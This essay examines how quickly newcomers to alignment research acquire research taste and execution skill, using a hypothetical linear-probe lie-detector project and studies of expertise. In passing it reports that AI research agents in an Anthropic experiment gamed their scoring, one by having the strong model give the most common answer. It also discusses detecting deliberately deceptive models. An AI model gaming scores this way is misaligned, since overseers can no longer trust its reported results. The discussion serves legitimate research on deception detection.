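# Research taste and execution skill: how fast newcomers to alignment research mature

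## What research taste and execution skill are

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Researchers need execution skill, which is the ability to carry out a specified experiment correctly and quickly, including the code, training runs, controls, analysis and write-up. They also need research taste, or research judgment, to make decisions that no specification covers, such as which problem to take up, which experiment to run, which result to trust and when to stop. People who plan for a rapid expansion of the field often assume that engineers and scientists from elsewhere can execute within months but will need years to acquire taste. Whether this is right depends partly on where the line between taste and execution falls, which researchers disagree about.

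### Questions without a ground truth

A researcher who wants a language model to get better at mathematics can train it, score it on a benchmark, change the training and score it again. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a future, more capable system will act against its developers' intentions once it is in use, and they cannot test that in the same way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that nobody can safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers therefore measure proxies. They run honesty tests, study small models deliberately given a flaw, or look for warning signs in a model's internal states, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the system they are worried about.

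Taste matters in that last step. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, as with writing the code for an experiment, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree, as with working out what a paper's results imply. They class choosing which research directions deserve people and money as one of the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment makes systematic errors. They are mainly criticizing the plan to hand alignment research over to AI systems, but this part of their argument applies equally to human researchers.

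Many questions in alignment have definite answers. A competent programmer can find out in an afternoon whether a given detector separates true sentences from false ones in a given dataset. It is harder to infer whether the result will hold in a deployed system. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studies ten failures chosen because benchmarks or automated audits can measure them, but it describes those measurements as only proxies for misalignment in deployment.

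### Broad and narrow definitions of taste

In 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has supervised more than twenty papers, proposed a deliberately broad definition of research taste. He defined it as the intuition and good judgment a researcher brings to any open-ended decision in a project when there is no obvious way to look up the right answer. Such decisions include choosing the problem, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, and designing an experiment whose outcome will discriminate between two explanations. He groups these together because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general ability, so getting better at one kind of decision helps with the rest. His definition therefore relies on an empirical guess. If the guess is wrong, someone could be excellent at designing experiments and very bad at choosing problems, and using the single word "taste"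 for both would obscure the difference.

Nanda breaks taste into four components. Intuition is the quick sense that an idea is promising or that a result looks wrong, and it develops slowly as a researcher sees the outcomes of many different projects. The conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field, including how the models work, what earlier papers established, and which technique suits which question. Researchers use it to explain or overrule their intuitions. The strategic picture is an understanding of what the field needs, which in alignment includes some view of how a piece of work would end up making powerful AI safer. Conviction is the confidence that keeps someone going through weeks of failed experiments. It differs somewhat from the others, since a person can have any amount of it and still be wrong, and Nanda warns that people usually acquire it well before their intuitions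 justify it. He also thinks that newcomers can learn the conceptual and strategic parts fairly directly, from papers and from talking to experts, whereas intuition requires experience.

Nanda distinguishes tactical from strategic taste. Tactical taste is judgment about which experiment to run next or how to interpret a result, where feedback comes in hours or days. Strategic taste is judgment about which problem or research programme to pursue, where feedback takes months or years. The distinction rests on how long it takes to learn whether a decision was right, and he expects people to improve faster when that time is short.

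Other researchers use "taste" more narrowly. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei divides the job into four skills: conceiving and selecting ideas, designing and executing experiments, writing the paper, and maximizing its impact. He counts only the selection of ideas as research taste. He groups experiment design with execution and calls it "typically straightforward", though he checks his results with colleagues in case he has missed something. Under this division, most of Nanda's tactical taste belongs to execution.

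Recent tests of AI systems use intermediate definitions of research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes judgments about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *rTaste* (2026) includes judgments about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcome, which excludes interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does include interpreting results, and its test separates choosing and interpreting experiments from coding them. For a problem fixed in advance, a "Researcher", who may be a human expert or an AI model, describes experiments in words and draws conclusions from the reports that come back. A separate AI coding agent, the same one for every participant, writes and runs all the code, which the Researcher never sees. Differences in the final score should therefore come mostly from the choice and interpretation of experiments.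 Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to play the Researcher, so the separation works for people as well as models, at least on problems where a score comes back quickly. They chose tasks with that property, which many alignment questions lack.

These tests also use different standards for good judgment. *IdeaTaste* scores a research proposal by how closely it matches what the research community went on to publish, while Jaffe and Sherburn score the Researcher on how well the chosen experiments worked. Agreement is how often two judges prefer the same idea, and accuracy is how often a judge's preference matches what happened when someone tried the idea. A whole field can have high agreement but low accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether without supporting evidence.

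The broad definition of taste is more useful for planning. A planner who takes taste to mean the choice of topic will conclude that newcomers need guidance only at the start of a project, and will leave them to make the mid-project decisions alone.

### A three-month project, decision by decision

Suppose a team wants to know whether a simple classifier can detect, from a language model's internal activations, when the model is stating something false. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). The classifier, called a linear probe, takes one such list *h* and computes a score *w·h + b*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted to labelled examples. If the score is above a threshold, the probe classifies the statement as true. The team has good reason to try this, because *The Geometry of Truth*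 (2023) reported evidence that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, and a linear probe can detect linear patterns.

The project below is hypothetical, but nearly all of its decisions have come up in published work on probes. Each decision is labeled by how soon a mistake would be noticed, and some labels are debatable.

| | Decision | When a mistake would show | Label |
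|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spend three months on detecting falsehoods instead of another problem | Months or years | Strategic taste |
| 2 | Settle what to detect: false statements, knowingly false ones, or attempts to deceive | Often only when other researchers object | Between tactical and strategic |
| 3 | Choose the statements to train on | Days, if someone runs the right test | Tactical taste |
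| 4 | Write the code that runs the model and stores its activations | Hours | Execution |
| 5 | Choose which layer and which tokens to read | Hours or days | Between execution and tactical |
| 6 | Fit the probe and score it on statements kept out of training | Hours | Execution |
| 7 | Choose a different kind of data to see whether the result carries over | Days | Tactical taste |
| 8 | Decide whether to believe a high score, and which rival explanation to test | Days | Tactical taste |
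| 9 | After a bad result, repair the probe, change the question or stop | Weeks | Between tactical and strategic |
| 10 | Repeat the runs on other models, compute error bars, write up the method | Hours or days | Execution |
| 11 | Decide what the result implies about deception by more capable systems | Possibly not before deployment | Strategic taste |

The choice of what to detect determines what a project ends up studying, though a newcomer might treat it as data preparation and simply download a dataset. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows why the choice matters. A model may say something false because it is mistaken. It may contradict what it otherwise treats as true, perhaps because the prompt has asked it to play a part. Or it may be trying to plant a false belief in someone to bring about some result. This last case worries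 alignment researchers most, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples of it that anyone can label with confidence. They describe a scenario from an existing honesty benchmark in which the model plays a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture, as if writing fiction, and the benchmark would score that answer as dishonest. A team that trained its probe on such examples might spend three months studying role-play without realising it.

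Researchers can largely leave the choice of layer to a loop in the code. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) settled on layer 20 of a small model after trial runs on layers 20, 25 and 31. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares three types of probe and three ways of handling the tokens, which tests choices that someone might otherwise have made by feel. With enough computing time, researchers can turn quite a few tactical decisions into execution like this, but it doesn't always work. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used a sensible mechanical rule: take the earliest layer that gave the best score on validation data. For most probes, this picked a layer near the middle of the model. For two probes it would have picked layers 4 and 5, so they set the rule aside, selected by performance on another dataset, and ended up at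 layers 22 and 36. Noticing that a sweep has given an odd result takes more than the execution skill needed to run it.

The same paper best illustrates tactical taste in deciding whether to believe a high score. Von Klinski and colleagues collected answers that three language models gave either as an ordinary assistant or in a persona, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight probes from earlier work. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen truthful answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

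A careful engineer could have produced those numbers with bug-free code and reported that the probes work. But the false answers always came after a persona prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could score well just by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, one probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another from 0.862 to 0.438. In a further test, the instruction was to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the right answer in round brackets was compared with a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such examples, which suggests that they had largely been responding to whether an answer follows instructions. Building such a dataset is routine once somebody has thought of it, but the ability to think of it is scarce, which is evidence against Wei's remark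 that experiment design is typically straightforward.

The team's decision about what to do next is neither quite "tactical" nor quite "strategic", because it depends on both experimental detail and what the project was for. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions demand the wrong answer, and their own probe reached 0.976 when the persona prompt was the same for both kinds of answer. On a different model, though, one of the older probes passed all three of their tests for rival explanations almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 under a shared persona prompt, so there is probably another confounder. The team could keep looking for it, turn the project into a study of what probes track, or give up. The closing question, whether any of this would carry over to a capable system that deceives on purpose, is hard to answer because the ground truth is missing.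 Smith and colleagues allow that detectors trained on simple cases may generalise to complex ones, but testing that requires examples of the complex cases.

### Three stages of maturity

How fast newcomers mature depends on what they eventually need to be able to do. It helps to separate three stages, which roughly match how Jaffe and Sherburn divide the labour in their test between the coding agent, the Researcher and whoever set the problem.

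At the lowest stage, a person carries out a specified experiment, such as fitting a probe to one set of statements at layer 20 and testing it on another. A newcomer is mature at this stage when a colleague can rely on the resulting number without redoing the work, and they mention anything strange they notice along the way.

In the middle stage, a person is given a goal, such as finding out whether a probe can detect known falsehoods in a particular model, and designs the approach. A mature researcher at this stage would spot the problem with the persona prompts before a reviewer did, claim no more than the data support, and know when to drop an approach.

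A person at the highest stage chooses the goal. Maturity is hardest to judge at this stage, because it should mean choosing problems that turn out to matter, and in alignment that may stay unknown for years. People instead rely on reputation and track record, which reflect whether others agree with a researcher at least as much as whether the researcher is right.

A claim about how fast newcomers mature means something different at each stage of research. Newcomers could easily learn to execute well within months but need years to learn to choose goals well. Much of the disagreement is probably about the middle stage, which Wei would class mostly as execution and Nanda as taste. Two people could agree on how quickly newcomers learn to design experiments and still disagree about how quickly they acquire taste.

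These stages differ from the types of researcher that people in the field often talk about. After interviews in 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, distinguished Iterators, who run many experiments within an existing line of work, from Connectors, who originate new lines from conceptual thinking. An Iterator can move through all three stages. According to yams and colleagues, inexperienced Iterators may work on something just because they have heard it is useful, and become more discerning later. Connectors try to choose goals more or less from the start, and often take a long time to produce anything important.

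How fast newcomers mature matters most when the field has to grow quickly, because they can't spend years working alongside experienced colleagues. Suppose a laboratory or a government concluded that it had six months to establish whether a new generation of AI systems could be trusted. It could probably find many surge staff, meaning capable engineers, physicists and statisticians willing to leave their current work at short notice. It would find far fewer senior researchers, meaning people who already set research directions in alignment and can direct others.

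Senior researchers could teach judgment, so that newcomers learn to make open-ended decisions well by themselves, or they could lend it, by making those decisions and leaving the newcomers to carry them out. Lending seems attractive when time is short because it requires only the lowest stage of maturity from the surge staff, but it takes up a lot of senior researchers' time. In the probe project, eight of the eleven decisions call for at least some taste, so twenty such projects running at once would require senior researchers to make 160 of these decisions every three months.

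## The case for a split and the views against it

Senior researchers need to make those 160 decisions only if newcomers can't soon make them well on their own. Nanda has argued that newcomers will be slow to reach that point, and his argument depends on how quickly people find out they were wrong.

### Feedback and the pace of learning

Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network in training. It starts out poor and improves with examples, so people learn fastest where they can repeatedly make a decision and see the outcome. Debugging lets them do this, as do tactical decisions, though a little more slowly. But a researcher can work on a badly chosen problem for a year before anyone is sure it was bad, and that year adds only one example. Nanda thinks people learn taste slowly because examples are scarce, not because taste is mystical or mostly inborn. He advises beginners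 to start with coding, running experiments, analysing data and explaining simple results, and to rely on a mentor or an established line of work when choosing a problem.

Surge staff also bring much of their execution skill with them. An engineer with ten years of experience has already been corrected thousands of times, and much of what they learned about finding bugs applies to any code. Nanda thinks research taste, by contrast, often translates poorly from other fields and may come with harmful habits. For example, an engineer from a product team may be used to shipping whichever version scores highest on the agreed metric. In the probe project, that habit would have led the team to accept a detector of persona prompts as a detector of falsehoods.

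In *You can't skip exploration* (2025), Oliver Sourbut gives a reason to expect research taste to transfer poorly between fields. He describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, meaning which experiment would teach people something they don't already know. General principles of exploring, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, carry over between fields, but the sense of what counts as novel doesn't, because it depends on what is already known in the field. He writes that expert researchers do contribute to other fields, but almost always after they have gained some depth in the new one.

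### When experts can trust their intuition

Psychologists have asked a more general version of this question. Daniel Kahneman, who studied how intuitive judgment goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who studied people whose intuition works, such as firefighting commanders, set out to write about their disagreements and found fewer than they expected. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues available at the time of a decision have a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and unambiguous feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise ties expertise to immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task.

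Firefighting and nursing meet both conditions fairly well. A building about to collapse gives early signs, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of experts, whose forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. More practice would not have helped, since there was little to learn. A baseless hunch can feel exactly like a skilled one, so the experts could not have detected the problem from how their judgments felt.

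An environment can be regular even when luck affects many outcomes. In poker, for example, a good player loses plenty of hands but learns to recognise favourable bets. A defender of research taste would probably say that choosing problems is similar, so nobody should expect a senior researcher to be right every time.

Tactical decisions in alignment research meet the conditions reasonably well. Language models behave regularly enough for people to learn, for example, that a probe trained on one kind of statement may fail on another, and a test takes only hours. But fast feedback can mislead. A team that believed its probe's first high score would have wrongly concluded that it had designed a good experiment. Kahneman and Klein use psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for settings where people learn the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician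 who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked out.

Something similar can happen with strategic decisions, where the first condition is already doubtful. If a respected researcher announces that a direction is promising, it will attract good people and computing time, and it will produce results. The researcher's record improves, even if another direction would have done just as well with the same support. The regularities may also change, so lessons about which projects succeeded with the models of 2023 may not hold for later ones. Sourbut describes research taste as a kind of capital that depreciates, and he thinks it depreciates quickly in a field that moves as fast as AI.

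People with excellent tactical taste could therefore have weak strategic taste. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the auditor's skill ends. This is a reason not to assume by default that judgment is a fairly general ability, as Nanda guesses.

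### How many projects it takes to tell taste from luck

Even if strategic choices have learnable regularities, the second condition requires practice, and a researcher gets very little. The arithmetic below uses invented hit rates to illustrate this. Suppose every project eventually gets a clear verdict of hit or miss, and someone choosing at random among respectable-looking projects would hit half the time. A researcher with real strategic taste has a higher hit rate, *p*. How many verdicts, *n*, would it take to tell that researcher from a lucky guesser?

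The answer depends on how often one is willing to be wrong. Let a guesser have at most a 5% chance of passing as skilled (a one-sided 5% test), and let the skilled researcher have an 80% chance of passing (80% power). The standard approximation is then

*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values on the normal curve that match the 5% and the 80%. For a hit rate of 60%, the top of the fraction comes to about 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives roughly 150 projects. Because the gap between the two hit rates is squared, halving the gap makes the number of projects about four times as large.

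| True hit rate | Judged choices needed | Time at four projects a year | Time at two projects a year | Time at one choice every working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 | about 40 years | about 75 years | about 7 months |
| 75% | about 23 | about 6 years | about 11 years | about a month |
| 90% | 8 | 2 years | 4 years | under two weeks |

In the middle row, a guesser scores 16 or more hits out of 23 projects a little under 5% of the time, and a researcher with a true hit rate of 75% does so about 80% of the time. Tactical taste differs in how quickly outcomes accumulate, as the last column shows. A researcher who makes one checkable tactical decision a day collects enough outcomes in seven months, while a lifetime of choosing projects might not supply that many.

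These figures are optimistic in assuming that every project gets a verdict, but pessimistic in that a person can improve without being able to prove it statistically. Nanda points out that researchers can learn much more from each project than whether it succeeded. They can write down predictions beforehand, then review what failed and ask whether the cause was bad luck, bad execution or a bad choice. This is good advice, but the researcher is then learning from an interpretation of the result. Whoever decides that a project failed because the problem was wrong, and not because the code was slow, has to draw on what they already understand about the field.

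So hardly anyone can learn strategic taste mainly from their own outcomes. It must come from other people, papers and explicit reasoning, or else it has little evidence behind it. A group of twenty researchers who each finish three projects a year would have 150 outcomes to learn from after two and a half years, if they shared their failures candidly and agreed on what counted as a success. Published papers are a poorer source than shared results because, as Nanda warns, they are biased towards what worked.

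The same calculation applies to senior researchers. Someone with ten years of experience and three projects a year has 30 outcomes, which is enough to reveal a 75% hit rate but far too few to reveal a 60% one. The feedback argument therefore gives good reason to expect newcomers to choose problems badly at first, but much less reason to expect that ten more years of choosing will make them good at it. If senior researchers do choose better, most of their advantage probably comes from what they have learned from others and thought through, and they should be able to teach some of that.

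### Taste as knowledge that people can pass on

Much of what looks like taste may be knowledge. In his *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, lists a lack of research knowledge or "intimacy" among the ways taste goes wrong. Nanda himself expects newcomers to learn the conceptual and strategic parts of taste fairly directly. The persona prompts in the probe project are an example. A newcomer who reads the paper by von Klinski and colleagues this week can avoid that mistake next week without having made it first. On this view, the newcomer lacks a few hundred such facts, and a good reading list and a patient colleague could supply them in months.

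Klein has spent much of his career showing that tacit expertise can often be put into words, which weakens the objection that experts couldn't write down the most valuable part of what they know. He and Kahneman describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers then took them through particular cases in detail and drew out a set of cues. Some of these had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff.

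A written version of an expert's judgment can even outperform the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which the psychologist Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted their answers from the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same policy more consistently. If senior alignment researchers are similarly inconsistent, a newcomer with a checklist of what they look for might do surprisingly well.

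Someone who thinks judgment develops slowly can accept all of this and still reply that the nurses' cues were worth teaching because a blood test could later confirm that the infant was ill. There is no corresponding test for a choice of research programme. An interviewer could draw out a senior researcher's cues in the same way, but could not tell which of them were superstition. Kahneman and Klein also argue that replacing judgment with a formula requires a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Strategic choices in alignment seem to meet none of these requirements.

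People who know a rule don't always use it, either. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample an experiment needed. They knew the relevant rules but followed their intuition and got it wrong. A newcomer can likewise read about confounders and still fail to see one in their own data. Knowing the existing traps also does little to help a researcher find the next one, as von Klinski and colleagues found with the older probe that passed all their tests and still failed.

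Yet Tversky and Kahneman told those statisticians to calculate the sample size instead of guessing it, which any newcomer can do. A beginner can also follow Klein's premortem on the first day. Before starting, a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. So a fair amount of tactical taste can probably be taught as knowledge and routine. The feedback argument is then strongest for strategic taste, where it is also hardest to say what an expert knows.

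### Taste as shared opinion

If strategic taste comes mainly from other people, someone who acquires it may only be learning to agree with them. Nanda recommends that beginners guess what their mentor will say before asking, and study the cases where they guessed wrong. At ten guesses a week, a beginner would get 150 answers in fifteen weeks, while 150 projects might take decades. But this teaches the beginner to predict the mentor, and whether it also helps them predict what will work depends on how good the mentor's judgment is. The earlier arithmetic suggests that the mentor may not know how good it is.

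Sceptics think that researchers across the field develop a common sense of what good work looks like, reward those who share it and call the result taste. The methods used to measure taste show how hard it is to rule this out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Baig and colleagues conclude that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, even though people often disagree. They don't claim that taste is only opinion, but a model that had perfectly learned the opinions of experienced researchers, and nothing else, would get full marks on their test.

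Attempts to find an outside standard have had problems too. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure part of taste by how fast a paper gathers citations, but said they suspected this proxy was flawed. Wei's advice to AI researchers helps show why. He suggests working on a hot topic or one that might become the next, and he considers promoting a finished paper the most underrated research skill. This may well be good advice for an influential career. But if promotion raises citations, then citations partly measure promotion, and choosing the next hot topic partly means predicting what colleagues will like.

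If the sceptics are right, newcomers could mature quickly, because people pick up a community's opinions faster than they learn to predict results. But having hundreds of newcomers rely on other people's judgment for six months would then mean having them pursue the existing consensus, and it might be wiser to let some of them follow their own ideas.

Klein's field offers a way to answer the sceptics because it has long had to rely on reputation. Its researchers usually identify experts by asking colleagues whom they would want in charge. Kahneman and Klein accept this method as long as there is also evidence that the consensus tracks real success. Fire captains' reputations meet that condition because everyone can see how far the fire spread. Alignment researchers' reputations get a similar check on tactical matters such as experiment design. Someone who keeps proposing experiments with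 uninterpretable results will lose colleagues' respect for good reason, so shared opinion about who designs experiments well is based at least partly on results.

The case for trusting shared opinion about research programmes is weaker. Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that none of them can judge, since they may have judged in haste. One reader made this objection under the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE*, doubting that its judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But even if experts agreed after longer reflection, that wouldn't show they were right. The only way to settle the sceptical view is to try out ideas that experts have ranked and see which ones work. Until someone does that for alignment research, it seems reasonable to trust senior researchers' tactical judgments more than their strategic ones.

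### Volume in place of taste

If taste is a way of picking the few experiments worth running, it matters less when researchers can run most of the experiments they think of. Sourbut stresses taste, but he says research output also depends on throughput and on how much a researcher learns from each observation, and he warns against underestimating throughput. Someone who is poor at choosing what to observe can partly make up for it by running more experiments.

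The clearest recent statement of this view comes from the AI company Anthropic. It is about AIs that do research, but the logic also applies to people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days refining the most promising published methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic concluded that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate" for a lack of taste. It also argues in *When AI builds itself* that most progress in AI is incremental.

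How far volume can make up for taste depends on how well the available test sorts good ideas from bad. In an invented example, a large group with little taste tries 200 ideas, of which 10 (5%) are good, and a small group with more taste tries 40, of which 10 (25%) are good. The test passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. Each group ends up with 8 real discoveries, so volume has made up for taste. But 19 of the large group's 27 apparent successes are false, compared with 3 of the small group's 11. If the test passed only 1% of bad ideas, the large group would have about 2 false discoveries, too few to matter much.

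Large groups therefore need less taste in choosing ideas and more in checking them. Anthropic accepts this and expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck as ideas become easier to generate. It says it deliberately picked a problem with a single, objective score, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Even on this problem, some agents found ways to score well without solving it. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model give that answer. People caught these cases and disqualified them. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement, although it cautions that it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

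A large volume of research also needs varied ideas. Anthropic gave each agent a different, fairly vague starting point. Without those hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. Surge staff could easily converge in the same way. Two hundred physicists who have read the same introductory papers would probably have overlapping ideas, and a senior researcher would have to steer them in different directions.

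Running many experiments is therefore a sensible plan for problems with a trustworthy score, but a poor one for problems where experts disagree about what a result means. A laboratory could sort its problems this way before the surge staff arrive and give the scored ones to anyone who can run experiments, though it would still need someone with research taste to judge which scores are trustworthy.

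### Judgment learned by executing

Some people in the field doubt the assumption behind all of the arguments so far, that executing and judging are different things. An older version of Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team*, says that the boundary between engineering and research in machine learning "has dissolved with the advent of large models". The company's page *Shape how AI meets the world* still tells applicants that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. It adds that about half of the technical staff had no prior experience in machine learning.

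Sourbut has a theory of why research taste and execution skill would be inseparable. He argues that people usually learn more by trying research than by reading or talking about it, because a description conveys much less than the experience does. On this view, people can develop taste in a domain only by working in it. Wei likewise compares research to sport or music, which people learn by practising.

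The probe project shows how this might work. Whoever writes the code that collects the model's answers will read some of them while checking that the code runs. That person may notice that every false answer comes from a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which a senior researcher who sees only the final score of 0.9 will miss. If this is typical, a strict division of labour deprives senior researchers of the details that good judgment depends on, and leaves the people who see those details without the authority to act on them. The taste of senior researchers who stop running experiments may also go out of date, if Sourbut is right about how fast taste depreciates.

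This is a serious objection to one way of organising a surge, but it barely changes the predicted timing. If people learn judgment by executing, they must execute first, and their judgment will become good later than their execution, which would explain the delay that planners worry about. The doubters would be right to reject any plan that keeps newcomers on specified tasks for years and expects taste to appear at the end.

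A project can draw the two skills from different people, even though people learn them together. In the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, human experts chose and interpreted experiments without seeing the code. Sourbut grants that different minds can propose, run and interpret experiments, although he expects the work to go better when these abilities are closely integrated. Anthropic's hiring also supports the split. On the older page where it describes the boundary as dissolved, the company also calls its candidates' experience in engineering and research "strongly bimodal" and explains that it had to design its interviews around that.

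The objection does affect what newcomers should do while someone else makes the decisions. Newcomers who only fit probes as instructed may learn no other skill. If they also have to predict each result, read the raw answers and hear why the senior researcher rejected an experiment, they get the kind of practice Nanda recommends with little extra effort. Whether this makes them mature faster is an empirical question, and we can't infer the size of any effect from Sourbut's argument.

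### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

People who hold these views could settle much of their disagreement if they knew the answers to the following questions.

- How long do engineers and scientists from other fields take before colleagues can rely on their alignment experiments without redoing them? If the answer is years, there is no quick supply of execution for anyone to direct.
- When experienced researchers rank ideas and someone then tries those ideas out, do the higher-ranked ones work more often? A clear yes would defeat the claim that taste is only shared opinion.
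- Does that accuracy rise with years in the field, and do accomplished scientists keep any of it when they change fields? The feedback argument predicts steady gains in tactical judgment, with slow or doubtful gains in strategic judgment.
- How much of a senior researcher's judgment can a newcomer use from written advice, checklists and a few conversations? The more they can use, the less the years of apprenticeship matter.
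- Do newcomers learn to design experiments by carrying out other people's designs, or only by making the decisions themselves?
- Which alignment problems have a test that rejects bad ideas reliably enough for volume to replace taste, and how large a share of the important problems are they?

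## How quickly execution skill carries over from other fields

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues asked 31 senior figures in AI safety, including researchers, heads of organisations and funders, what kinds of people the field needed. They concluded that almost all Iterators had first proved themselves in another field, often as highly productive engineers in industry or academia. But a recruit from the general talent pool could still need "six months or more of upskilling", because Iterators need deep knowledge of the domain. Surge staff who needed six months of preparation would be ready only as the six-month emergency imagined earlier ended. Yams and colleagues judged it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside the field, since people improve at reasoning about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it.

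The estimate is too imprecise to plan around. Because yams and colleagues published a distilled consensus from anonymous interviews, readers can't tell how many interviewees would put the figure at six months, or why. Nobody timed any newcomers. MATS also sees few people start from scratch, because its research phase lasts only ten weeks and it prefers applicants who are "90 percent of the way there". Elsewhere in the same piece, yams and colleagues write that it usually takes years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully, but also that a technically able person with a problem and a supportive community can become useful "relatively quickly". Both claims may be true if they refer to different jobs.

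The big AI companies wanted Iterators who could design a series of experiments as well as run it, so some of the six months is presumably spent developing tactical taste. To estimate how long execution alone takes to learn, we need to look at its parts separately.

### What engineers and scientists bring

The table roughly shows what a typical person from each background brings and lacks. There are many exceptions, such as software engineers who have spent years running controlled experiments on websites.

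| Part of execution | Software engineer | Machine-learning engineer | Experimental scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programming | Strong | Strong | Can usually write analysis scripts, but has less practice with code that others must maintain |
| Training and running large models | Has to learn deep learning and its tools | Strong, though often new to examining a model's internals | Has to learn the tools, but often knows the mathematics |
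| Working in a large company codebase | Knows how to find their way around one, but not this one | Much the same, and recognises more of the components | Often new to it |
| Controls and baselines | Checks that code does what it should, but seldom has to rule out rival explanations | Routinely uses baselines and held-out data, but may not ask what a score really measures | Looks for rival explanations by habit, but doesn't know the usual ones for language models |
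| Statistics | Often rusty | Varies a lot | Usually good |
| Write-up | Has written documentation, but few papers | Varies with research experience | Has written papers, under another field's conventions |

None of these people has every skill, but a software engineer and an experimental scientist together would have nearly all of them except experience with models. A lab that paired them might run reliable experiments sooner than one that waited for each to learn the other's skills.

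### Learning to work with models

Software engineers who move into alignment research tend to find that they can already program but need to learn machine learning. One such engineer, deco, had set aside twelve months for the move and hesitated over a three-month research programme partly for this reason. The programme valued deco's engineering background, but deco most needed to learn machine learning. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* lists topics for engineers in this position to study, including linear algebra, PyTorch (the standard software for building neural networks) and TransformerLens (a library for examining what happens inside a language model). It recommends allowing about a year for learning and job hunting together. Surge staff would need less time because they would already have the job, but the guide doesn't separate the time for learning from the time for job hunting.

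Physicists' accounts vary widely. In *From Physics to AI Safety*, a physicist who already had a basic knowledge of neural networks describes setting aside a month to study transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The physicist planned two weeks for exploration and one for writing, with a week to spare. The physicist had hoped to do some meaningful analysis with existing methods, but cut the project back to learning the fundamentals and left existing interpretability research for later.

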